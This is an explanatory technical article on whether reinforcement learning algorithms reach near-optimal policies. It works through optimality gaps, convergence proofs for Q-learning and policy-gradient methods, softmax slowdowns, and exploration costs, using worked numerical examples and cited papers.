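# Do reinforcement learning algorithms find near-optimal policies?

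## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to find a near-optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robot controllers, programs that play board and video games and, more recently, language models. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the expected total reward. Since this is the algorithm's only objective, the simplest prediction is that training will produce the behaviour that maximises it. Theorists have proved this prediction correct for some algorithms under strict conditions. Whether it also holds for the neural networks that people train in practice is a harder question.

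### The task and its optimum

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that pushes itself back and forth along a line. The state must include the agent's velocity as well as its position, because both affect where it goes next. The best policy for an agent that sees only its position may do worse than the best policy for one that sees both, so a claim about optimality has to specify what the agent can observe.

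A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it for one episode, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish, produces a return: the total reward of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode might never end, and it puts more weight on early rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, also reads 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will stop at the next step.

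A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. Its Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action in a state and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as every other policy's, and there may be several optimal policies. A policy's optimality gap is the optimal expected return minus its own, and a near-optimal policy is one with a small gap. Whether a gap is small depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every gap by 100 without changing the ranking of policies.

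Suppose an agent chooses once between "left", which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and "right", which gives a reward of 10 after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, right is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The Q-function at the start is 1 for left and 5.9 for right, so the optimal policy always goes right. A policy that picks each action half the time has an expected return of 3.45, which leaves a gap of 2.45 from the optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.5, right is worth only 0.31, so left is optimal. The two actions are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.63.

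A policy's gap therefore depends on the MDP and the discount factor. The agent that always goes left is optimal at a discount factor of 0.5 but falls 4.9 short of optimal at 0.9. If its designers trained it at 0.5 and then judged it by long-run results, they would think the algorithm had failed to optimise, even though it had optimised the objective they gave it.

The gap between a policy's value and the optimal value can be large even in a tiny environment. Santana gives an example with a grid of 25 cells, adapted from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, in which bumping into the edge gives a reward of -1. In one special cell, every action gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to the far side of the grid, four steps away. Under the optimal policy, the agent walks straight back and earns the 10 again every fifth step, so the special cell has a value of 24.42 at a discount of 0.9. Under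 a policy that moves at random, the same cell has a value below 10, because the agent wanders and keeps hitting the edge.

### Two families of algorithm

A computer can calculate the optimal policy without any learning if it knows all the transition probabilities and rewards and there are few enough states. Reinforcement learning is for the other cases, where the agent has to learn by acting. Most reinforcement learning algorithms are either value-based methods or policy optimisation methods. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says that value-based methods define the policy implicitly, through a value function, while policy optimisation methods represent it explicitly and adjust its parameters.

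Q-learning is the classic value-based method. It relies on an equation that the optimal Q-function satisfies, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state. Its policy is to choose the action with the highest estimate, except that it occasionally acts at random to explore actions whose consequences are still uncertain.

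The left/right example shows how indirect this can be. Suppose the estimates are stored in a table, start at zero, and move all the way to their new target at each update. The first trip to the right changes only the entry for the last step, which becomes 10. The second trip sets the entry before it to 9. The entry for choosing right at the start doesn't reach 5.9 until the sixth trip. Before then, a learner that has tried left at least once will rank left higher.

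A method that stores a separate number for every state or state-action pair, as here, is called tabular. It cannot generalise from one state to another, and games like chess have too many states for any table to hold. Function approximation instead represents the policy or value function with fewer parameters than there are states, typically using a neural network. The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states.

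Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. If the agent goes right with probability p, its expected return at a discount of 0.9 is 1 + 4.9p. The slope is positive everywhere, so following it takes p to 1. A real algorithm does not have this formula, so it has to estimate the slope from sampled episodes. REINFORCE does this most simply, by adjusting the probability of each action taken in proportion to the return that followed it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adds a learned value function, which makes the estimates less noisy, and a clipping rule that discourages large policy changes in a single update. Murphy also lists PPO among the methods for training language models.

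### Why the optimal policy is the usual first guess

One reason to start from the optimal policy is that defining the task is enough to give a prediction of what the algorithm will learn, without further assumptions about networks or learning rates. Murphy defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises the expected sum of rewards, the quantity that training tries to increase.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes policy iteration, an idealised algorithm that eventually reaches an optimal policy by repeating two steps. It calculates the exact Q-function of the current policy, then builds a new policy that takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Starting from the coin-flipping policy in the example, one round is enough, since the calculation gives 1 for left and 5.9 for right, so the new policy goes right.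 One can read both Q-learning and policy gradients as rough, sampled versions of policy iteration.

Finally, researchers can study optimal policies without knowing how the agent will be trained. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that certain symmetries in an environment are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power over it. The proof concerns the structure of MDPs and does not mention networks or training. Such results are attractive because the definition of optimality stays the same when training methods change, which happens every few years.

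None of this shows how close real training comes to an optimal policy. Policy iteration needs the exact Q-value of every action in every state, which a learner with finite experience and a network of limited size doesn't have. A theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained agent only if the agent's optimality gap is small, or if the theorem's reasoning still holds when the gap is large.

### Splitting the gap

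When a trained agent falls short, the size of the gap does not reveal the cause. A useful way to look for the cause is to insert two intermediate policies between the optimal policy and the learned one. One is the best policy that the network can represent with any setting of its parameters. The other is the best policy, among those the network can represent, that the collected data could support. The gap is then the sum of three differences:

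- the optimal return minus the return of the best representable policy (the representation shortfall);
- the return of the best representable policy minus that of the best policy the data could support (the data shortfall);
- the return of the best policy the data could support minus that of the policy learned (the learning shortfall).

Suppose that, in the left/right task at a discount of 0.9, the network cannot put more than 90% of the probability on either action. The optimum is 5.90 and the best representable policy earns 5.41, so the representation shortfall is 0.49. If the data include episodes that reached the 10, they support that policy and the data shortfall is zero. If training still ends with the coin-flipping policy, which earns 3.45, the learning shortfall is 1.96, and the three shortfalls add up to the gap of 2.45 found earlier. Suppose instead that the experimenter cut every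 episode short before the 10 arrived. The best policy these data support goes left as often as the network allows and earns 1.49. The data shortfall is then 3.92, and better optimisation on the same data would not reduce it.

Theoretical papers make similar distinctions. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) distinguish tabular policies, a class that always contains an optimal policy, from restricted classes that may not. For restricted classes, they bound the gap of one method, the natural policy gradient, with separate terms for approximation error (from the limits of the function class), estimation error (from having a finite sample) and a remainder that shrinks as the number of updates grows. An older paper, *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, separates the "estimation issue", how much and what kind of experience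 a learner needs, from the "optimization issue" of searching for the best policy once the estimates are good.

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers. Berseth (2025) points out in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that the learner has to compress its collected experience into such a network. An agent can therefore happen upon excellent behaviour, have it in its recorded data, and still learn a policy that does not reproduce it, a problem that more exploration does not fix.

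The split has two weaknesses. First, "the best policy the data could support" is ambiguous. It could mean the policy obtained by copying the best recorded episode, by joining good stretches of different episodes, or by fitting a model of the environment and planning with it. The better the policy we assume the data could support, the larger the learning shortfall becomes. Second, the parts affect one another during training. A policy that has learned badly collects the next batch of data, so an early learning problem can later show up as a data problem. Similarly, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues multiplies the approximation error by a factor that measures how poorly the training distribution covers the states an optimal policy would visit.

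The optimality gap also differs from cumulative regret, the shortfall summed over the whole of learning, which is what "regret" usually means without an adjective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes cumulative regret, for an agent whose performance counts while it learns, from simple regret, for an agent that first trains and is then judged on its final policy. Simple regret is the same as the optimality gap. An agent that goes left in a hundred episodes before settling on right has a cumulative regret of about 490 and a gap of zero.

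### Inductive bias

The three shortfalls are all differences in return, but more than one policy can achieve the highest return. In Santana's grid, every action in the special cell leads to the same place for the same reward, so all of them are optimal. Something other than reward must determine which one a trained agent takes. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process favour some policies over others that its data and reward support equally well or better. It can come from the network's architecture, its initial parameters and the details of the update rule.

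Inductive bias adds to the optimality gap only when it favours a policy that scores worse than an available alternative. If the two policies score the same, the bias adds nothing to the gap, but the agents may still behave differently. For example, suppose that in every training episode the door on the right is green and the door on the left is red. "Go right" and "go through the green door" then earn identical returns, and both have a gap of zero. Measuring return on those episodes cannot show which rule the network has learned.

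Inductive bias can also affect learning before the agent receives any reward. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) studies how a network's architecture shapes exploration before training, including whether the agent travels in a fairly straight line or drifts as in a random walk. Suppose the agent in the left/right task also had to choose right at each of the five later steps, and a single left turn ended the episode. An untrained policy that flipped a fair coin at every step would reach the 10 in one episode out of 64. A policy that picked a direction at random at the start of each episode and kept to it would reach the 10 in half of its episodes. The two agents would therefore start training on very different data.

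### Three claims that sound alike

"Reinforcement learning finds the optimal policy" can mean that the trained agent is near-optimal on the tasks it trained on. The optimality gap measures this directly, at least where the optimum is known.

Finding a near-optimal policy can also mean that the agent is near-optimal in new situations. Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one MDP from generalising across different MDPs, as when a video game builds a new level for every episode. An agent can generalise across states but not across MDPs. In the two-door task, the agent that learned "go right" and the one that learned "go through the green door" both had a gap of zero in training. If the designers swap the colours, the "go right" agent still earns 5.9, but the "green door" agent earns 1.

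It can also mean that the agent itself aims at reward, so that it represents reward somewhere in its own processing and chooses actions because they lead to it. In REINFORCE and PPO, the training algorithm uses the reward to decide how to change the parameters, and the policy only has to turn states into action probabilities. In the example, a policy that consists only of the instruction "go right" has a gap of zero without representing reward at all. Murphy writes that the agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, and Santana imagines an agent reasoning that it must stop at an obstacle or else receive a penalty of 10. This usual way of introducing the subject is fine as a description of the objective, but it makes it easy to assume that the agent itself aims at reward.

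Aiming at reward also doesn't guarantee a small gap. An agent might seek the 10 but be wrong about where it is. Researchers disagree about how often training produces reward-seeking agents. High returns on the training tasks are weak evidence either way, because an agent that goes right out of habit earns exactly as much there as one that goes right to get the 10. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to move the 10, give the agent some way to notice, and see where it goes.

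## When is reaching the optimal policy proven?

Theorists have proved that several reinforcement learning algorithms reach an optimal policy. Nearly all of these proofs are for tabular problems with finitely many states and actions, and they make different assumptions about what the learner knows. Some put no limit on how long learning takes, so an algorithm can satisfy a theorem about convergence "in the limit" even if it needs 10²⁰ updates to come near the optimum.

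### Policy iteration and Q-learning

In policy iteration, each new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and strictly better in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. Since a finite MDP has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, the process must eventually stop at an optimal one.

It also gets close quickly. Agarwal and colleagues list a bound of about γᵀ/(1 − γ)² on the gap after T rounds, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, this falls below 0.01 after 88 rounds, however many states there are. If the Q-values are wrong by up to ε, the bound gains a term of ε/(1 − γ)². At a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 could then widen the gap by as much as 100, the highest return possible.

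Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that tabular Q-learning, which has only experience to learn from, converges to the optimal Q-function with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink suitably. The step size α is the fraction of the distance to its target that an estimate moves in one update. For each state-action pair, the successive step sizes have to satisfy

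α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

An infinite sum of step sizes lets an estimate recover from any starting error, and a finite sum of their squares ensures that random noise eventually averages out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

In the left/right task, estimates could move all the way to their targets (a step size of 1) because nothing in the task was random. Suppose the reward of 10 were replaced by either 0 or 20, decided by a coin flip. With a step size of 1, the estimate for the last step would keep jumping between 0 and 20. With a step size of 1/n on the nth update, it would equal the average reward so far, which tends to 10.

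Under the theorem, the agent can choose actions in any way, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. This condition is easy to meet in a 25-cell grid. In chess, an agent will never see most positions even once, so the theorem guarantees nothing about how well it plays after any feasible amount of training. The theorem also applies only when the estimates are stored in a table. If a neural network replaces the table, the estimates may not converge.

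### Why following the gradient might fail

Policy gradient methods use gradient ascent, which stops at a stationary point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. Expected return isn't a concave function of the parameters (roughly, a single dome), even for tiny tasks, so a proof can't rely on concavity to show that every stationary point is a global maximum.

Suppose an agent has to go right twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, with no discounting. It goes right with probability p at the first step and q at the second, so its expected return is pq. This function is not concave, because it is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1 but only 1/4 halfway between, where a concave function would be at least 1/2. Its gradient is (q, p), which is zero when both probabilities are zero. An agent that starts there and follows the gradient therefore never improves, although its return is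 as far below the optimum as possible.

Starting half of the training episodes at the second step is enough to remove the bad stationary point. The expected return over training episodes becomes ½pq + ½q, whose slope with respect to q is ½ when both probabilities are zero. So q rises, which makes the slope with respect to p positive, and p rises too.

### Gradient domination

Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a general result for tabular policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves. They use a property called gradient domination, which means that some measure of the gradient's size, multiplied by a constant, is always at least as large as the optimality gap. A small gradient then implies a small gap, and no bad stationary points can exist. Their inequality is

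optimality gap ≤ D/(1 − γ) × G

where G is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts from moving in a straight line to any other policy. D is the distribution mismatch coefficient:

D = max over states s of d*(s)/μ(s)

Here d*(s) is the share of discounted time an optimal policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts there. D is large when training episodes rarely start in a state where an optimal policy spends much of its time. If an optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where 1% of training episodes start, D is at least 20. If no episode starts there, D is infinite and the inequality is useless. In the two-step task, D is infinite if every episode starts at the first step, but at most 2 if half start at the second.

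The inequality holds because a policy with a gap must give too little probability to a better action in at least one state that an optimal policy visits. If the policy is stored as a table, the algorithm can raise the probability of that action without changing the policy in any other state, so the gradient points towards the improvement unless the current policy never reaches the state. If the policy is a network, the same parameters determine its actions in many states, so improving it in one state can reduce the return from another, and the gradient can be zero even though better actions exist.

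For projected gradient ascent, which follows the gradient and then moves the result back to the nearest valid set of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues derive a limit on the number of updates:

64γ|S||A|D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the gap to reach. Such a bound is called polynomial, and theorists generally regard polynomial bounds as good news. The actual numbers can still be enormous. Take 100 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a target gap of 0.1 and episodes that start evenly across the states. If an optimal policy never spends more than 10% of its time in one state, D is at most 10, and the bound comes to about 230 trillion updates. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, report a later improvement that replaces ε² with ε and removes one factor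 of 1/(1 − γ).

Methods of this kind cannot avoid some dependence on the starting states. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. They consider policies that give every action a positive probability but choose the correct one less than a quarter of the time. When H is 1,000, the gradient at the start of the chain is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the gap is at least 125. This gradient has no sampling error, but ordinary computer arithmetic would still round the resulting update away. Algorithms designed to systematically explore tabular MDPs can solve the same chain in a reasonable number of steps.

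### Softmax policies

Few people train probabilities directly. The usual choice is a softmax policy, which has a number called a logit for each action. To obtain the probabilities in a state, the policy exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so they always add up to 1. The gradient with respect to the logit of action a in state s is proportional to

(how often the policy visits s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a)

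where π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and A(s, a), its advantage, is its Q-value minus the value of the state.

The middle factor weakens gradient domination. If an excellent action has a probability near zero, its logit hardly moves, so a nearly deterministic policy has a tiny gradient whether it is good or bad. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent still reaches the optimum in the limit if the gradients are exact, the learning rate is small enough, and an episode can start in any state. They could not say how long this takes, but conjectured that the time might grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

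A task with one state and three actions shows the problem. The actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Its average reward is 0.892. In a one-state task, the gradient on each logit is the action's probability times its reward minus the average:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
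| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.0078 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.01 | −0.0089 |

The second-best action is barely better than average, but its logit rises about seven times as fast as the best action's because the policy takes it 98 times as often. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best action at first becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. Its probability falls to about 0.0056 before recovering.

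Suppose the worst action has disappeared, leaving only the other two, and let p be the probability of the best action. For small learning rates, p grows at a rate of 0.2p²(1 − p)² per unit of time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. One factor of p comes from the gradient, and the other arises because a change in the logit has little effect on a probability that is already small. It takes about 540 units of time for p to rise from 0.01 to one half, and about 5,060 for it to rise from 0.001 to one half. At a learning rate of 0.4, these are about 1,350 and 12,700 updates. The average reward stays close to 0.9 for most of that time, so someone looking at the learning curve could easily conclude that training had finished.

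Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran a similar simulation with three actions, whose rewards were 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

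They also proved a rate of convergence. With exact gradients, the gap after t updates is at most a constant times 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. For tasks with many states, c is the lowest such probability across all states, and the bound also depends on D, the number of states and the discount factor. They showed that 1/t is the best possible rate for this algorithm, apart from the constant. But c depends on the training run, so nobody knows it in advance, and halving it quadruples the bound.

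Mei and colleagues proved that in a one-state task, if all actions start with equal probability, the best action's probability never falls. They also proved that with K actions, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the optimum is at most 5K²/t after t updates. For three actions, 900 updates are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

### How bad can it get?

Equal starting probabilities do not help in general once there are many states. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an MDP on which softmax policy gradient is extraordinarily slow under conditions that look favourable. The gradients are exact, episodes start evenly across the states, all actions begin equally likely, and no state has more than three of them. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. For any discount factor between 0.96 and 1, any learning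 rate η below (1 − γ)²/5 and any number of states |S| of at least c₃/(1 − γ)⁶, there is an MDP on which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the gap, averaged over starting states, down to 0.07. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive and do not depend on the MDP, but the paper does not give their values. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. It appears in an exponent of an exponent, so the time grows faster than exponentially with the horizon.

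The MDP is a chain of key states, each with many auxiliary states attached. The first two key states take at least |S|/η updates to learn. Each later key state takes at least about t^1.5 updates, where t is the number needed by the key state two places before it. If the first key state took 1,000 updates and we ignore constants, the third, fifth and seventh would take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

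The three-action example suggests how delays can multiply like this. In a one-state task an action's reward is fixed, but in a longer task its Q-value depends on what the policy does afterwards. While the policy is still poor in later states, the action that leads to them may have a lower Q-value than its alternatives, so training reduces its probability. By the time the policy improves in those states, the action's probability may be tiny, and the time to recover grows roughly as one over that probability.

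This is consistent with the 1/t rate of Mei and colleagues, because their constant c can be small enough to account for the delay. Poor coverage by the starting states can't explain it, because D is at most |S| in this construction. An algorithm can therefore have a convergence theorem, exact gradients and good coverage and still be impractically slow on some tasks.

It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary tasks. The theorem shows that hard MDPs exist, and Li and colleagues designed theirs to be hard. Even at a discount factor of 0.96, 1/(1 − γ)⁶ is about 240 million, so the theorem covers only very large state spaces unless c₃ is small. I would not expect a randomly chosen task to behave this way, but the milder version in the three-action example can arise under ordinary conditions, when one action is nearly as good as the best and the policy already prefers it.

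### Changing the update

Several modifications avoid the slow recovery. For example, Agarwal and colleagues restore a polynomial bound by adding a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero.

Practitioners more often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the policy then converges exponentially fast, but to the optimum of the modified objective. In a one-state task, that optimum gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ), where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. With the rewards of the three-action example and a temperature of 0.1, the final policy takes the best action 73% of the time and has a gap of about 0.027. A temperature of 0.02 reduces the gap to less than 0.001, but lower temperatures can make learning much slower. In one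 of Mei and colleagues' bounds, the number of updates grows in proportion to exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at 0.02.

The natural policy gradient has the best guarantee of the methods here. It rescales the gradient to account for how much each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, this cancels both the frequency of visits and the probability of the action, so each logit simply moves in proportion to the action's advantage. With exact advantages, equal starting probabilities and a large enough learning rate, Agarwal and colleagues proved that it reaches a gap of ε within

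2/((1 − γ)²ε)

updates, regardless of the number of states or actions and with no mismatch coefficient. In the 100-state task for which projected gradient ascent had a bound of 230 trillion updates, this is 2,000.

With only the two better actions left, the learning rate times the number of steps must reach about 46 for the natural gradient to raise the best action's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 69 to raise it from 0.001 to 0.5. This product is therefore 1.5 times larger when the best action starts out ten times less likely. Under the ordinary gradient it is more than nine times larger, a growth that can be compared even though the two methods' learning rates are not directly comparable.

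Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO, which they class as a relative of the natural gradient, works better in practice than the plain method. That seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover PPO. It assumes that the algorithm is given the advantage of every action in every state it could reach, including states that the current policy almost never visits. A real learner would have to explore to estimate these advantages, so the mismatch coefficient is missing partly because the theorem assumes away the need to explore.

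Another approach is to change the order of learning. *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps H and a separate policy for each step. Its method trains the last step first and works backwards, so the later decisions are already good when each earlier one is learned. The paper's bounds grow as H³ for this method and as H⁵ for training all the steps at once. For 100 steps, H⁵ is 10,000 times H³. Most deep reinforcement learning trains all the steps together.

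### Updates as practitioners make them

The policy gradient results so far assume exact gradients, but real algorithms estimate them from sampled episodes. Klein and colleagues write that very little is known about whether plain policy gradient reaches the global optimum with sampled gradients, even in the standard discounted setting. They prove such a result for tabular softmax policies in fixed-length tasks, where large enough batches keep the sampled updates close to the exact ones. With small batches, a run of unlucky samples can leave the policy stuck on a poor action.

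PPO and similar algorithms also estimate the wrong gradient. The correct gradient of a discounted objective weights a state reached at step t by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. In practice, programmers sample uniformly from all the steps in the collected episodes. If γ is 0.9, a state reached at step 50 should have about 0.5% of the starting state's weight, but it gets the same weight.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that policies stored in a table still converge to the optimal return despite this bias. The result covers the average biased update, at any constant learning rate, for both directly parameterised and softmax policies. The proof requires that episodes can start in any state. Depending on the type of task, it also requires either that every policy eventually finishes the episode or that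 every policy keeps visiting all the states. Because each state in a table has its own parameters, giving a state the wrong weight changes how fast the policy improves there but not which actions it comes to favour. The biased update can converge faster than the correct one, depending on how often an optimal policy visits each state.

With shared parameters, the weights also determine which states the policy favours when it can't do well in all of them. For general policies, including suitably smooth neural networks, Wang and colleagues prove only that the correct gradient repeatedly becomes small, down to a squared size of order (1 − γ)². Without gradient domination, a policy with a small gradient can still be far from optimal. In their experiments with small neural networks on two grid tasks and a simulated two-link arm, biased and corrected training generally became more alike as the discount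 factor approached 1. At lower discount factors, the biased version sometimes learned faster than the corrected one and sometimes slower.

The table below compares the main guarantees with normal practice in deep reinforcement learning. Every guarantee of reaching an optimal policy assumes a tabular representation. One guarantee allows for a neural network but ensures only a small gradient. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues for restricted policy classes also allows for networks, but its approximation error is usually unknown.

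| Algorithm | Guarantee | Conditions practical deep RL can meet | Conditions practical deep RL usually breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | Optimal policy after finitely many rounds | Bounded rewards | Exact Q-values for every state and action |
| Q-learning (Watkins and Dayan) | Optimal Q-function in the limit | Bounded rewards | A table; unlimited visits to every state-action pair; step sizes that shrink as required |
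| Projected gradient ascent (Agarwal and colleagues) | Gap of ε in polynomial time if D is finite | Small learning rate | A table; exact gradients; starting states that cover an optimal policy's states |
| Softmax policy gradient (Mei and colleagues) | Gap shrinks as 1/t, but can take exponential time or worse (Li and colleagues) | Softmax probabilities; small learning rate | A table; exact gradients; episodes that can start in any state |
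| Softmax policy gradient with entropy bonus (Mei and colleagues) | Exponentially fast convergence to a policy that stays partly random | Entropy bonus | A table; exact gradients; episodes that can start in any state |
| Natural policy gradient (Agarwal and colleagues) | Gap of ε within 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates | Roughly equal starting probabilities | A table; exact advantages in every reachable state |
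| Biased updates, tabular policy (Wang and colleagues) | Optimal return in the limit | Uniform sampling of recorded steps; constant learning rate | A table; average rather than sampled updates; episodes that can start in any state |
| Biased updates, general policy (Wang and colleagues) | Small gradient, with no limit on the optimality gap | Uniform sampling of recorded steps; shared parameters | Average rather than sampled updates; episodes that can start in any state |

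## What does limited exploration cost?

Most convergence guarantees assume either that the learner has access to the value of every action or that it will eventually try every action in every state often enough. In practice, a learner has only the data from its own episodes, and in some tasks it would need an astronomical number of episodes to find any reward.

### One sequence in a million

Suppose a task lasts ten steps, offers four actions at each step, and gives a reward for exactly one sequence of actions. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried. Even a learner that never repeats a sequence has to try half of them to have a 50% chance of finding the reward.

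Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that a deterministic task cannot be harder than this. With A actions and T steps, there is an algorithm that has at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy in any such task within

T × ⌈Aᵀ/2⌉

time steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. No algorithm can promise to beat this by more than T steps. The bound is about 5.2 million steps for the ten-step task and about 11 trillion for a task twice as long. An agent that acts at random does somewhat worse, because it repeats sequences it has already tried. It needs about 7.3 million steps for an even chance in the ten-step task.

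The worst case requires every sequence of actions to lead somewhere new. Suppose instead that the task is a combination lock with ten positions and four actions at each. The correct action moves the agent to the next position, and any other action drops it into a dead end for the rest of the episode. Random actions open the lock in one episode out of 1,048,576 on average. But a learner that remembers which actions it has tried at each position can rule out one action per failure, so it opens the lock within 31 episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a general bound for R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes every action is excellent until it has tried it. R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states. The lock has eleven states, so the bound is 440 steps.

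### Sparse and deceptive rewards

A reward is sparse if it is zero for almost all behaviour. Sparse rewards are a particular problem for policy gradient methods, because these methods learn nothing before the first success. If every return is zero, every REINFORCE update is zero, and the policy after 100,000 failed episodes is the same as at the start. PPO's learned value function doesn't help, because it learns to predict zero everywhere, so no action looks better than any other.

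The exact gradient in the lock task is very small but not zero. If each correct action has a probability of 1/4, raising one of these probabilities by 0.01 increases the expected return by 0.01 × (1/4)⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. But a learner that estimates the gradient from episodes will estimate it as zero unless one of them opens the lock.

Adding a small reward nearby can make the optimum harder to find. In one version of the left/right task, the agent has to keep choosing right for five more steps to reach the 10. Going left at the start gives 1, and going left later ends the episode with nothing. For a policy that flips a coin at every step, going right at the start is worth 5.9 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.18, where 5.9 is the discounted value of the 10. Training therefore makes left more likely at the start, so the agent reaches the later steps less often and has fewer chances to improve there.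 Yet going right at the start only becomes the better choice once the agent's probability of choosing right at each later step is at least 0.70. Researchers call such a reward deceptive because following it leads away from the optimum.

### Settling on the worse action

A learner can also stop exploring too soon when reward is plentiful. Policy gradient methods usually sample on-policy, meaning they collect episodes with the policy they are training. As that policy comes to favour an action, the learner tries the alternatives less often and has fewer chances to discover that one of them is better.

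In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) analysed this in a task with one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0. Their learner uses the natural policy gradient, the method with the best guarantee when the advantages are exact, but here it receives only the reward of the action it has just taken. Before each update, it subtracts a fixed number, called a baseline, from the reward. Practitioners use baselines to make updates less noisy without changing the average update. With a baseline of −1, the rewards become 2 and 1, so taking either action makes the learner more likely to take it again.

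Let p be the probability of the better action. The algorithm adjusts x = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of that action. With a step size of α, drawing the better action raises x by 2α/p, and drawing the worse one lowers x by α/(1 − p). The division by each action's probability makes up for how rarely the policy draws it. The average change is

p × 2α/p − (1 − p) × α/(1 − p) = α

which is always positive. With exact gradients, the policy would therefore improve at every update.

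With sampled gradients, a run of unlucky draws can have a permanent effect. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5. If the learner draws the worse action first, p falls to 0.27, which makes the worse action more likely on the next draw. The table shows what happens if the learner keeps drawing the worse action, and compares this with the plain policy gradient at the same step size.

| Draws of the worse action in a row | p under the natural gradient | p under the plain gradient |
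|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.0027 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.10 |

Under the natural gradient, p soon shrinks by a constant factor with each draw. Multiplying together the probabilities of drawing the worse action every time gives about 24%, so nearly a quarter of runs would never try the better action.

The plain gradient multiplies each change in x by p(1 − p), so its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. After n draws of the worse action, p is roughly 2/n. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the learner is certain to draw the better action eventually. This may take a long time, though, and Chung and colleagues found that the plain gradient could also stay near the worse action for long periods in practice.

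They proved that the natural gradient can get stuck in this task with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size. They also ran 100 simulations of 200 updates at each of three step sizes. With a baseline of −1, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.
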